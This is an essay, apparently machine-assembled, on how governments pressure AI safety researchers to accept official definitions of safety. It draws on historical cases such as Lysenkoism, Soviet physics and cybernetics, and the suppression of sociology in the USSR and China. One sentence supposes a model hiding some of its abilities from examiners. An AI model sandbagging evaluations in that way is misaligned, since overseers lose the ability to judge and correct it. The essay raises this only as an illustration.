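# Government pressure on AI safety researchers to adopt official doctrine

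## What is an official safety doctrine, and how can a government press researchers to accept it?

An official safety doctrine is a government's authorised account of what AI safety means, which risks are real and what counts as evidence that an AI system is safe. Any government that tests AI needs some such account, because its testers must first decide which dangers to look for. It becomes a problem when officials press researchers to uphold the doctrine regardless of what their evidence shows. Twentieth-century governments put this kind of pressure on geneticists, physicists and, above all, social scientists. Researchers who study the dangers of AI now work close to governments, and the governments of the United States, Britain and China all have views about the purpose of that work.

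### The research, and who controls it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers disagree about what the field includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, defends a broad conception on which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias or privacy. Many safety researchers describe their goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) confines safety to unintended harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the research into four areas: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, building systems that meet a specification, monitoring systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. A typical project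 might test how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, and asks whose intentions and values should count. The second question is unsettled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the values could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two camps, one treating alignment as a problem of control and the other as a problem of justice. They found that more than four in five collaborations in 6,442 conference papers stayed inside a single camp, though the exact figure depends partly on the keywords they used to sort the papers. Experiments cannot settle whose values an AI system should follow,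 so a government that already has an answer can press researchers to accept it.

The Singapore agenda gives a fair picture of who does AI safety research. Its contributors come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, from universities including Oxford and Tsinghua, and from nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety. Companies hold most of the resources the others need. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and OpenAI's Stargate computing infrastructure project has pledges of $500 billion over four years. The US government's AI testing centre, first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI and now CAISSI, has $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the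 US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Access to the models is the scarcest resource. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and study it without permission, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. To examine a closed model before its release, a researcher needs its owner's consent. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, who often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An executive order the following month encouraged developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A government can therefore press researchers through the salaries and grants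 it pays and through its dealings with the companies that hold the models.

### Three doctrines

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, is close to a doctrine that safety means protection from catastrophe. It identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of the technology, including misuse and loss of control, and treated fairness and privacy as broader concerns.

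In its recent statements, CAISI treats safety as a matter of national security. Its agreements with developers concern security-related capabilities, and it describes its subject as "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). These risks include hostile actors using a model to develop chemical weapons or tampering with the data that trains American systems. A literal reading of the phrase would put dangers that an examiner can show today ahead of arguments about systems that do not yet exist.

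Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list, so safety there partly means that a model's output is politically reliable.

If a model refused to help with weapons, criticised the ruling party and hid some of its abilities from examiners, an official concerned with catastrophe would worry most about the hiding. A security agency might pass it on the weapons test, while a censor would fail it for the criticism. One government can hold several of these doctrines at once, and none of them is absurd. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) observes that "safety" already has many definitions in AI, which vary by community and seldom match what the word means to engineers in defence and other safety-critical fields. A government can usually find a definition that suits it and has the support of respectable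 scholars, so its choice of definition is weak evidence of bad faith.

### What officials press on, and with what

Government pressure can target people, topics or conclusions. The fullest comparison of historical cases is *"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003), in which four historians examine six countries. Germany's National Socialist government targeted people. In its first year it forced out perhaps 15 percent of the country's scientists on racial and political grounds, and it paid little attention to the research of the rest when judging their political acceptability. Mao's China targeted topics when it treated basic research as neglect of a scientist's practical duties. It targeted conclusions in the early 1950s, when many scientists had to renounce Mendelian genetics, Gestalt psychology and other theories that the party considered bourgeois.

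Dismissals, topic bans and forced conclusions do different kinds of damage. A dismissed scientist's results stay in the journals, where colleagues can still check them. A forbidden topic leaves a gap in the literature that outsiders may never notice. A forced conclusion adds a claim to the literature that its own author may not believe.

The instruments run from mild to severe. Where no other source appears, the examples come from Gordin and colleagues.

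1. Preferred vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.
2. Grant terms. In 1950 American scientific organisations fought off a plan to put applicants for unclassified National Science Foundation research through FBI background checks, but accepted a loyalty oath as the price of getting the foundation's bill passed.
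3. Appointments. Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI after four days in 2026; White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
4. Control of publication. After the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, some Chinese physicists could not get leave to present their new theory of particles to an international gathering in Beijing.
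5. Loyalty tests. In 1950 the regents of the University of California required all employees to sign a statement that they did not belong to the Communist Party. Dozens of faculty members left in protest, and the university dismissed others, some of them tenured.
6. Closure. Most Chinese universities shut from 1966 to about 1971 and neither admitted nor graduated students.
7. Imprisonment. The Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had broken with the officially favoured agronomist Trofim Lysenko, died of malnutrition in prison in the early 1940s.

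The instruments are ranked by how much each burdens the researcher. Their effect on knowledge is a separate matter and often hard to judge from outside. The "super intelligence" order, for instance, binds agencies rather than university scientists, leaves existing grants alone and defines the new term to cover exactly what the law already calls AI. It changes no finding, but it does conflict with a technical term. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. A federal scientist who follows the order needs another phrase for that possibility, which is among the things safety researchers most want to discuss.

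A program's name can also change before its work does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026 and said it would ask existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), the agency said the change reflected "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption. But the six task groups listed in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* still include one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security.

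Silence is even harder to interpret. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. An instruction from senior officials would explain the silence, but so might the loss of two directors within months or caution among the remaining staff.

### Steering and capture

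Steering occurs when a government influences which questions get studied but leaves the answers open. Capture occurs when a field's accepted terms, topics or conclusions follow a patron's wishes rather than the evidence. Every funder steers the research it pays for. During the Cold War, American scientists came to depend on military money, and the historian Paul Forman has argued that this drew them, knowingly or not, towards research that would benefit their patrons. But Gordin and colleagues found very few clear cases in which anti-communism shaped the content of American science.

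A practical way to tell steering from capture is to look at what happens to researchers who report unwelcome results. Suppose a government pays laboratories to test whether AI models help people build biological weapons. That is steering, and probably sensible. It remains only steering if a team that finds the models don't help can publish the result and still have a fair chance at the next grant. If only alarming results win renewal, or only reassuring ones, the field is drifting towards capture.

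The boundary becomes less clear over time, because decades of steering can leave whole subjects unexplored. Gordin and colleagues concede that nobody will ever know what American scientists might have studied without the influence of the national security state. Historians have no way to count projects that were never proposed, as they can with dismissals.

Pressure on a product also differs from pressure on the research behind it. China's rule on core socialist values governs what a chatbot may tell the public. The White House order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers the models that federal agencies use. An engineer can train a model to satisfy either rule while a colleague studies how well the training worked and how it affected the model's accuracy, and freely reports the results. Once officials decide what the colleague may report, they are putting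 pressure on the research itself. Alignment research is more exposed to this than most fields because companies use its methods to make models comply.

### Ideologically correct science

Some states have gone well beyond steering research. Gordin, Grunden, Walker and Wang use the term "ideologically correct science" for attempts by a state, or factions within it, to remake a science's content and institutions to fit an ideology. In the four-step pattern they describe, the state purges unacceptable scientists and purges or transforms their institutions, recruits acceptable scientists, trains new ones in new institutions, and finally obtains the approved science.

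The Soviet Union came closest to the full sequence. From the early 1920s the government promoted young scientists whose views it found acceptable, such as the physicist Lev Landau, over older professors. After a 1928 trial in which prosecutors accused engineers of industrial sabotage, it campaigned against "bourgeois specialists" for about three years. It assigned teaching to politically vetted staff but allowed research institutes to have a more mixed staff. In biology, the government approved Lysenko's theory of heredity, then banned almost all genetics research in 1948. Even in the Soviet Union the steps came out of order, and many of the specialists quietly got their positions back.

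Gordin and colleagues warn that their concept, if it means a total, coordinated and intentional programme, "never happened, indeed never came close". Germany carried out the purge, but the "Aryan physics" movement lost the contest for official backing to established scientists who could offer wind tunnels and the prospect of nuclear weapons. China's Red Guards stopped nearly all research and produced few approved theories, if any. The most likely candidate is the straton theory, which some of the physicists who developed it could not present in Beijing. It held that protons and similar particles consist of smaller "stratons", and its philosophical justification was Mao's remark that matter is infinitely divisible. But it was also essentially compatible with the quark model that Western physicists were developing, and Gordin and colleagues judge that it was mostly ordinary research, described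 in official language so that it could continue.

By its own account, the comparison gives up depth for breadth, and it concentrates on the most striking cases, so it cannot show how often this kind of pressure fades early. The pattern also needs care as a diagnostic, because almost any new government replaces some officials and founds some institutes, and those steps prove little unless approved findings follow.

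Scientists in these very different regimes responded to attacks in similar ways. They won over their critics or found other patrons inside the state, and then made themselves useful, very often to the military. They seldom responded by demanding intellectual freedom.

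## Why did some natural sciences fall to official doctrine while others escaped?

Historians say physics survived in both Germany and the Soviet Union because it was useful to the state. Soviet genetics fits this explanation poorly, because the government banned it even though few sciences had more to offer a country that repeatedly ran short of food.

### Soviet genetics

In the 1920s the Soviet government supported geneticists generously because it wanted their help with farming. Nikolai Vavilov, the best known of them, travelled to about 50 countries to build a seed collection for breeders. His network had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

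Lysenko, the son of Ukrainian peasants, made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, or chilling seeds before sowing so that the plants develop sooner. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that researchers had studied the technique since the nineteenth century without seeing it raise yields. Lysenko promised that it would, and he also claimed that chilling altered a plant's heredity and could permanently turn winter wheat into spring wheat, which geneticists already knew to be false.

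Isaak Prezent, a philosopher who worked on Marxist readings of Darwin, joined Lysenko in the early 1930s and helped him build these claims into a general theory of heredity and evolution. They called it Michurinist biology, after a celebrated fruit breeder whose own ideas were quite different.

The debates of the time make it doubtful that genetics fell because it offended Marxism, since both sides could find support in the official philosophy. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) describes how Lysenko's supporters called genetics "idealistic", "bourgeois" and "fascist" in December 1936. The geneticists replied that their theory was thoroughly materialist, and they pointed to their own campaign against racist biology. When the two sides met again in October 1939, Stalin had just made his pact with Hitler. Lysenko dropped the word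 "fascist", and the geneticists said less about opposing fascism.

Lysenko had Stalin's sympathy. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) notes that as early as 1906 Stalin had written approvingly of Lamarckian inheritance, the idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

Lysenko also promised faster results, offering new crop varieties in two or three years. Breeders said a new variety took at least 12 years, according to Soyfer (2001), while Borinskaya and colleagues report that geneticists promised one in four or five. Collectivisation, which forced peasants onto collective farms, had thrown agriculture into crisis, and officials wanted results quickly. In 1931 they ordered vernalization on a large scale, although leading breeders had advised thorough testing first. By 1935 it had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because it reduced germination. Lysenko blamed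 enemies for the problems, and this explanation appealed to Stalin.

In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, a post Vavilov had once held. The following year Lysenko and Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison three years later.

Some teaching and research in genetics continued until 1948, and after the war geneticists gained ground. They asked British and American colleagues to criticise Lysenko in print, which impressed Soviet officials while the wartime alliance lasted. Once the Cold War began, their foreign ties counted against them. Another famine had killed about 2 million people, and Lysenko was promising 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare from a branching variety, when ordinary yields were 700 to 800.

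Stalin personally edited Lysenko's main speech for the Lenin Academy's meeting of 31 July to 7 August 1948. *Soviet Biology*, the English text of the speech, contrasts the "feeble metaphysical 'science'" of the American geneticist Thomas Morgan with what Lysenko claimed was his own effective science. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. After Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his speech, three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

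### What the campaign cost

Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists and agronomists killed in the purges of the late 1930s, but the best available figures come from Borinskaya and colleagues. The government shot 12 of the Lenin Academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs.

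In the autumn of 1948 alone, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, put the total affected at several thousand, which includes people who were demoted or removed from leading posts as well as those dismissed. Officials also had textbooks and mutant strains destroyed. At least three biologists killed themselves.

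Popular accounts add a far larger number of famine victims. University of Houston's *Lysenko* (2021), a radio script, says millions starved as Stalin put Lysenko's claims into practice. European Scientist quotes the writer Sam Kean's guess that Lysenko probably killed more people than any other individual scientist. The dates count against the strongest version of this claim, because Lysenko was still running a laboratory in Odessa during the famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people. The main causes of that famine were collectivisation, grain seizures and crop failure. Madan makes the milder claim that Lysenko prolonged the shortages, partly by forcing farmers to sow seeds too close together. But the public dispute over the theory behind this practice, that plants of the same species do not compete, dates from 1947.

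Lysenko's harm to Soviet science is much better documented than his harm to harvests. Young summarises work by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, who found no sign in wheat-yield statistics that Lysenko had harmed that crop, although one of his methods, planting in clusters, may have wasted a billion roubles. However, both biologists were Marxists, and steady yields don't show how much better Soviet farms would have done with modern breeding.

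Some genetics survived under another name. Pavel Lukyanenko bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods and told the 1948 session that his work rested on Michurinist biology. Like the Chinese physicists with their stratons, he presented ordinary research in official terms. This was easier for a breeder, who could point to his wheat as proof that his methods worked, than for a professor who lectured on chromosomes and could not disguise the subject. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov take Lukyanenko's later success as evidence that the campaign was less thorough than historians had thought.

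Lysenko's position weakened before Stalin died. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of him inside the Central Committee in the early 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, who liked Lysenko and believed his promises, then kept him in favour for another decade. The government restored genetics in 1965, after Khrushchev's fall, but the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the Lenin Academy until 1978, and a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted into the mid-1980s.

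### Soviet physics

Soviet physicists faced attacks for almost thirty years. Critics called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealist", which in Soviet usage meant denying that the world exists independently of the mind. They also called the theories too abstract for practical use. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) argues that physicists used the atomic bomb project to defend themselves and so spared their field the fate of genetics.

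Physics came closest to falling to official doctrine in 1949, when officials were preparing a conference on the subject for March. Stalin cancelled it. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), The American Spectator's review of David Holloway's history, reports that he told Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, "Leave them in peace." In Holloway's book, Stalin adds that they can always shoot the physicists later.

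According to a well-known story, physics escaped because the Soviet atomic bomb project needed it. Beria reportedly suggested a purge of relativity and quantum mechanics to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, who answered that the bomb's design depended on both. The story is third-hand, so its exact wording is not very reliable. But Vizgin points out that nuclear physicists did rely on both theories, and on particle accelerators that relativity helps to explain.

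Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, gives more weight to how the participants behaved. He argues that scientific disputes imitated "intra-Party democracy", a kind of meeting that had fairly clear rules of confrontation and whose outcome depended on what the participants did. One episode in the genetics dispute seems to fit. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, head of the party's science section, criticised Lysenko before an audience of party officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology*. Yet Stalin had privately promised Lysenko the party's support the previous October, so the contest was probably less open than it looked to Zhdanov.

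Physics came through the 1930s before the atomic bomb could have protected it. Gordin and colleagues suggest that the subject was then too unimportant to Soviet leaders to be worth capturing. Kojevnikov's study of elections to the Academy of Sciences supports this. Between 1928 and 1932 the party fought openly for Communist candidates in the social sciences. In physics, the heads of four major institutes each secured junior memberships for three close associates, which suggests that the physicists had settled the matter among themselves. Individual physicists were still not safe. Police arrested one of the four institute heads, Pyotr Lazarev, in 1931, and the authorities closed his institute.

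Protecting scientists also required concessions. In August 1948, the president of the Academy of Sciences, Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and Nikolai's brother, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology. "Everything is so sad and shameful," he wrote in his diary. In return for his endorsement, he was able to handle the purge internally, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

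Physicists later used their standing to help the geneticists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter by three biologists asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy, and within two years physics institutes were housing genetics laboratories.

### "Aryan physics"

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, wanted to rid German physics of Jewish influence, in which they included much of modern theory. They had scientific prestige and an ideology close to the government's, but they lost out to the applied mathematician Ludwig Prandtl, who worked with wind tunnels, and to Werner Heisenberg, who did nuclear research. Gordin and colleagues explain that the Aryan programme produced nothing the regime could use. Nazi leaders who despised science saw little point in an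 Aryan version of it, while technocrats in the leadership backed whoever could get practical results.

The scientists who prevailed over the Aryan movements kept their theories by serving the government. Gordin and colleagues judge that the movements' main effect was to push other scientists "further and faster" toward National Socialism. Established scientists competed for patrons by offering help with conquest and racial policy, and researchers from many fields eventually helped select the victims of mass murder.

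Their victory did not bring back the physicists who had already gone, though relativity survived in Germany. The historian James Andrews estimates that Germany had forced out perhaps a quarter of its physicists, and he counts ten Nobel laureates in physics among its losses between 1933 and 1945.

Scientists who wanted to be useful to the Nazi regime could not always produce the findings it wanted. They could not prove that an Aryan race was superior, or even supply a biological test for membership of it. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 therefore had to define a Jew by religion, and the persecution went ahead without scientific support.

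### When usefulness protects

These cases suggest that a science is protected when officials believe they need it to get something they badly want, and that usefulness alone is not enough. Officials spared physics because they believed its theories were necessary for the atomic bomb, and nobody offered Stalin a quicker way to build one without quantum mechanics. Geneticists were useful too, but Lysenko promised more wheat sooner.

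How soon a false promise comes to light also matters. A bomb test gives a plain result within seconds. A poor harvest may be due to weather, soil, bad management or a bad theory, so Lysenko could always blame something other than his theory. From 1938 he also ran the academy that should have been checking his claims.

A demand for usefulness can even endanger a science. In *Why dogma into science won't go*, Turney reviews a history of the affair by Nils Roll-Hansen, who concludes that "bad science grew out of good" under a particular science policy. The early Soviet government was right to want better crops and had excellent scientists working on them, but its impatience gave an advantage to the person least careful about his promises. Three disputes are too few to establish a rule, and historians have studied them partly because they were so dramatic, but they suggest that practical value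 alone does not protect a science.

### Soviet cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was a forerunner of AI research. In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers and journals denounced it as a reactionary American pseudoscience. Borinskaya and colleagues list it among the fields endangered after 1948, whereas Andrews thinks dogma affected it less than it affected more applied subjects. These views are easier to reconcile given that Soviet engineers went on building computers for the military while the press attacked the theory.

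In 1955 the country's leading philosophy journal, which had published one of those attacks, printed a defence of cybernetics by Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexei Lyapunov. Sobolev was a mathematician with a senior post in the nuclear programme, and Kitov ran a military computing centre. They presented cybernetics as a general theory of information, computing and automatic control. Military usefulness had again given scientists room to argue, this time for a subject that had already been publicly condemned. In its new programme of 1961, the Communist Party promised to apply cybernetics widely in industry, research and planning.

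In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how this success changed the field. Soviet scientists had first adopted cybernetic language because it let them discuss biology, linguistics or economics precisely, without the vague and politically loaded vocabulary of the official philosophers. Once the party approved of it, researchers and administrators with little interest in the original ideas relabelled their work as cybernetics to gain money and standing. The language became nearly as empty as the one it had replaced, and officials used it to defend arrangements that the early enthusiasts had hoped to reform.

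People learned to use the word because it brought them the benefits of official favour. Nobody needed to ban a rival theory or arrest its supporters for this to happen.

### When official philosophy helped

Official ideas did not always damage research. The historian Loren Graham argues that some Soviet scientists freely used dialectical materialism, the state's philosophy of nature, as a source of good ideas. Gordin and colleagues find the argument persuasive and accept that such work occasionally produced significant results.

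Lewontin and Levins, who tried to apply Marxist philosophy in their research on evolution, offer a plausible account of how it could guide science. In the passages Young quotes, they treat it as a set of reminders, such as that history may leave a trace or that isolating a phenomenon may hide the effects of its surroundings. They deny that it can settle a particular question about nature. A biologist can still test such a reminder in the laboratory and find it unhelpful, a freedom that Lysenko's critics lost in 1948.

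A sceptic may reply that Soviet scientists had to praise the official philosophy whether or not it had helped them, so historians will often struggle to tell real inspiration from praise given for self-protection. Lewontin and Levins count pioneering work on the origin of life among Marxism's successes. Alexander Oparin, the Soviet biochemist famous for his theory of how life began, also supported Lysenko. In August 1948 the Academy of Sciences elected Oparin to head its biology division in place of the physiologist Leon Orbeli, who had refused to repent.

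## How did communist governments shut down sociology?

Marxism already had a theory of society, called historical materialism. As the party taught it, this theory held that the way people produce what they need shapes their politics, laws and beliefs, and that societies develop according to laws of history. Sociologists in the Soviet Union, and later in China, therefore had to persuade their governments that a second account of society was needed. Soviet biologists and physicists could at least argue that their results agreed with Marxism, because it had no detailed theory of genes or atoms.

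### From sociology to historical materialism

Russian sociologists founded a national society in 1916, a year before the Bolsheviks took power. In 1920 one of them, Pitirim Sorokin, argued for teaching sociology in terms many revolutionaries could have accepted. He wrote that people did not yet know how to make a criminal honest or a lazy man hard-working, and that they would go on failing against social disasters until they learned the laws of social life.

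Two years later the government expelled Sorokin from the country, along with philosophers such as Nikolai Berdyaev and Semyon Frank. A commission under the education ministry began a campaign against "bourgeois professors", and the authorities pushed them out of higher education over the rest of the decade. Gennady Batygin, a historian of sociology whose account opens Prokazin's reader *История советской социологии* (2014), writes that openly non-Marxist sociology did not exist in Russia after 1922. Party institutions, above all the Institutes of Red Professors, took over the questions sociologists had studied. Resistance was strongest in Petrograd, according to Weinberg's *Historical background*, but courses in philosophy and sociology dwindled.

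For a while the party's theorists willingly called historical materialism a sociology. Lenin had written in 1894 that Marx was the first to put sociology on a scientific basis. Nikolai Bukharin, the party's most influential theorist in the 1920s, presented historical materialism as a system of sociology in his 1921 textbook. But by then Lenin had come to dislike the word. In May 1920 he filled the margins of an earlier book by Bukharin with comments such as "ha-ha", and wrote "Bravo!" where Bukharin finally put "sociologist" in ironic quotation marks. Few people knew of these notes until Stalin defeated Bukharin in 1929. Bukharin's opponents then used them as evidence that his sociology was un-Leninist.

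Philosophers around Abram Deborin, who ran the journal *Under the Banner of Marxism*, helped destroy Bukharin's school. One of them, Nikolai Karev, tried to have sociology classed as a bourgeois science. Soon afterwards, in June 1930, three members of Deborin's own society attacked the group in *Pravda*, and the Central Committee condemned it the following January. Karev and several others later fell victim to Stalin's repression. Deborin expected arrest and thought of killing himself, but he survived and kept out of philosophical debates from then on.

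Their defeat made the word "sociology" acceptable again. In 1936 the same journal stated that Marxist social science was sociology, and that Stalin had used the word "in a positive sense". But independent research did not resume. In an essay on historical materialism, Stalin set out the propositions that students had to learn, including the claim that new ways of producing things arise spontaneously, whatever people intend. A sociologist might have wanted to test that claim, especially since the Soviet government was planning the country's industrialisation.

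### Was Soviet sociology ever banned?

Many writers say that the Soviet government banned sociology. *China Studies*, an encyclopedia article on the sociology of China, reports that Stalin denounced it as a "bourgeois pseudo-science" and banned it from Soviet universities. Batygin rejects the usual story that sociology was a forbidden science whose name people could not say aloud. Kozlova (2016), in *Post-revolution Period of Russian Sociology*, also disputes the ban. She argues that the state tried to make sociology Soviet and failed, and that the discipline faded because it lacked the freedom and conditions to develop.

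The Soviet Communist Party formally banned pedology, the study of child development. On 4 July 1936 its Central Committee issued a decree against "pedological distortions" in the schools. The decree abolished the posts of school pedologists, ended the teaching of pedology as a separate subject and withdrew its textbooks. The party accused pedologists of using tests and questionnaires to send too many normal children to special schools. It also accused them of teaching that heredity and a fixed environment decided a child's fate, which conflicted with the government's claim to be remaking people.

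Batygin and Kozlova are probably right that sociology had no equivalent decree. But Kozlova's contrast between missing freedoms and outright suppression seems too sharp, since the government had expelled some leading sociologists and driven others from their posts. Weinberg notes that sociology had virtually disappeared as an independent discipline by the mid-1930s and stayed that way for about twenty years.

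The lack of a decree left a small opening. By the autumn of 1946 the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy had something like a sociology section, led by M. P. Baskin, to study and criticise foreign theories. Its members and other official critics of "bourgeois sociology" could read Western books that most Soviet scholars never saw. Batygin argues that their careful summaries, despite the insults, brought a good deal of Western thought into the country. The criticism served as cover, but it preserved knowledge of other people's research better than it preserved the ability to do research.

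### Surveys without sociologists

The Soviet government never stopped studying its population. From 1918 a department of the party's Central Committee sent questionnaires to provincial committees, and it tried to survey the mood of workers and office staff every week. The army's political directorate surveyed soldiers. In February 1922 the secret police instructed its officers to report on the mood of every group in the population and on whatever might change it.

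The police used informers and opened people's letters, so officials had good reason to trust police reports more than the party's own. The police compiled these reports into a monthly review of the country's political condition, with tables. Other summaries for the leadership had titles such as "Rumours of War" and "The Political Physiognomy of the Village". The state restricted the open use of such information in print and research, and academic sociologists did not begin large surveys until the early 1960s.

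Batygin is unsure whether to call this work scientific, because its purpose was political control and officials had an interest in making their departments look good. He still considers the results a fairly objective historical source. They were of no use to scholars at the time, because nobody outside the government could check the methods or learn from the mistakes.

The arrangement fits an argument quoted in *Sociology and totalitarian regimes*, a post on the blog Legally Sociable. Rulers without elections or a free press need information about the public more than democratic governments do, but they fear what researchers may discover about the regime's weaknesses. Ideally, they would "obtain sociological data without the sociologists". The Soviet government came close to doing so for about thirty years.

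### China before the ban

Sociology was well established in China when the Communists took power in 1949. St John's University in Shanghai had opened a department in 1914, and Tsinghua University dates its own to 1926 (*Department of Sociology*). Many of the first teachers were foreigners, and early students read about Chicago gangs and Polish immigrants. By 1949 the leading sociologists were Chinese, and they had written some of the world's best early studies of peasant villages. Reliable totals for staff and students are hard to find. *The Making of a Sociology with Distinctive Chinese Characteristics* (Cao, Yan and Lovrich, 2024) quotes a 1952 judgement that few countries outside the United States and Britain had teachers and institutions as good as China's.

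Fei Xiaotong was the best known of these scholars. He was born in 1910, took his doctorate in London under the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, and published *Peasant Life in China* in 1939. He wrote quickly and clearly for newspapers, on subjects from rural literacy to the authority of village elders. *Fei Xiao Tong* (Morgan, 2014) describes him as a member of the China Democratic League, a party of intellectuals that wanted a middle way between the Communists and the Nationalists. In 1949 Fei stayed in China, expecting to both support and criticize the new government.

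Most of his colleagues stayed too. They had done fieldwork and studied poverty and other social problems, and they thought a government planning a new society would want that experience. They also tried to meet its ideological demands. In March 1950 Fei published an article on how to reform sociology departments. He reported that professors at three Peking universities had unanimously resolved that Marxism-Leninism was now the basis of social science. *The New Sociology in China* (Skinner, 1951) describes a group of sociologists who prominently supported the new government's policies. Their approved curriculum included several courses entirely on Russian society.

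### The closures of 1952

These efforts delayed the end of sociology by about two years. In 1952 the government closed every sociology programme in the country as it reorganised higher education on the Soviet model to train more engineers and technicians. By 1953, 182 of 221 universities and colleges remained, and the number of comprehensive universities, which taught a wide range of subjects, had fallen from 49 to 14, according to *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954*.

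Chinese officials argued that sociology dealt with social problems, which a socialist society was not supposed to have. "Therefore, we don't need sociology," as *Sociology in China* (2010) sums up their reasoning. The party also had its own method of "social investigation", which Mao had helped to develop while organising peasants in the 1920s. Its investigators went to villages to advance the party's goals and did not claim to be neutral. *China Studies* concludes that China had no room for "two rival sciences of society", especially when sociologists could use their professional standing to question policy.

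*Sociology in China*, in the magazine Contexts, traces China's ban on sociology partly to Lenin's view that the sociology of Auguste Comte, who named the field, was bourgeois. If Batygin and Kozlova are right, Chinese officials copied a Soviet ban that was never formal.

Some sociological expertise survived the closing of departments. Ethnology, which in China meant the study of ethnic minorities, remained an established discipline, and Fei became deputy director of the Central Institute of Nationalities in Beijing. But ethnologists could not study the Han majority, who made up 94 percent of the population, so Fei, an expert on Han villages, was cut off from most of his subject. Psychology survived better than sociology because it came to count as a natural science.

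### The campaign to lift the ban

In January 1956 Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, called for better conditions and more respect for intellectuals. In May Mao invited them to speak, with the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". Soviet policy was changing too, and in August a Soviet delegation attended the world congress of sociology for the first time.

Fei and three other leading sociologists, Pan Guangdan, Wu Jingchao and Chen Da, wrote articles and gave speeches in favour of restoring their discipline. They said that sociology could help a socialist country understand social change and social problems, the same argument that had failed in 1952. Fei offered his own career as evidence that the two sciences could coexist. He wrote that he had studied Marxism-Leninism and reformed his views, and could still use his old training in his work on minorities.

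He was more daring about the countryside. He wrote that it was incorrect to doubt that collective farming was superior, but also incorrect to believe that it solved every problem. He asked readers not to seize on one or two of his sentences to show that he was being negative. On 24 March 1957 the *People's Daily* published his best-known article of the campaign, which compared the mood among intellectuals to early spring.

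On 15 May Mao told party leaders in an internal article that he would strike back when the time was right, according to the 8964 Museum, while in public he kept encouraging people to speak. In June the *People's Daily* began printing more and more attacks on "rightists".

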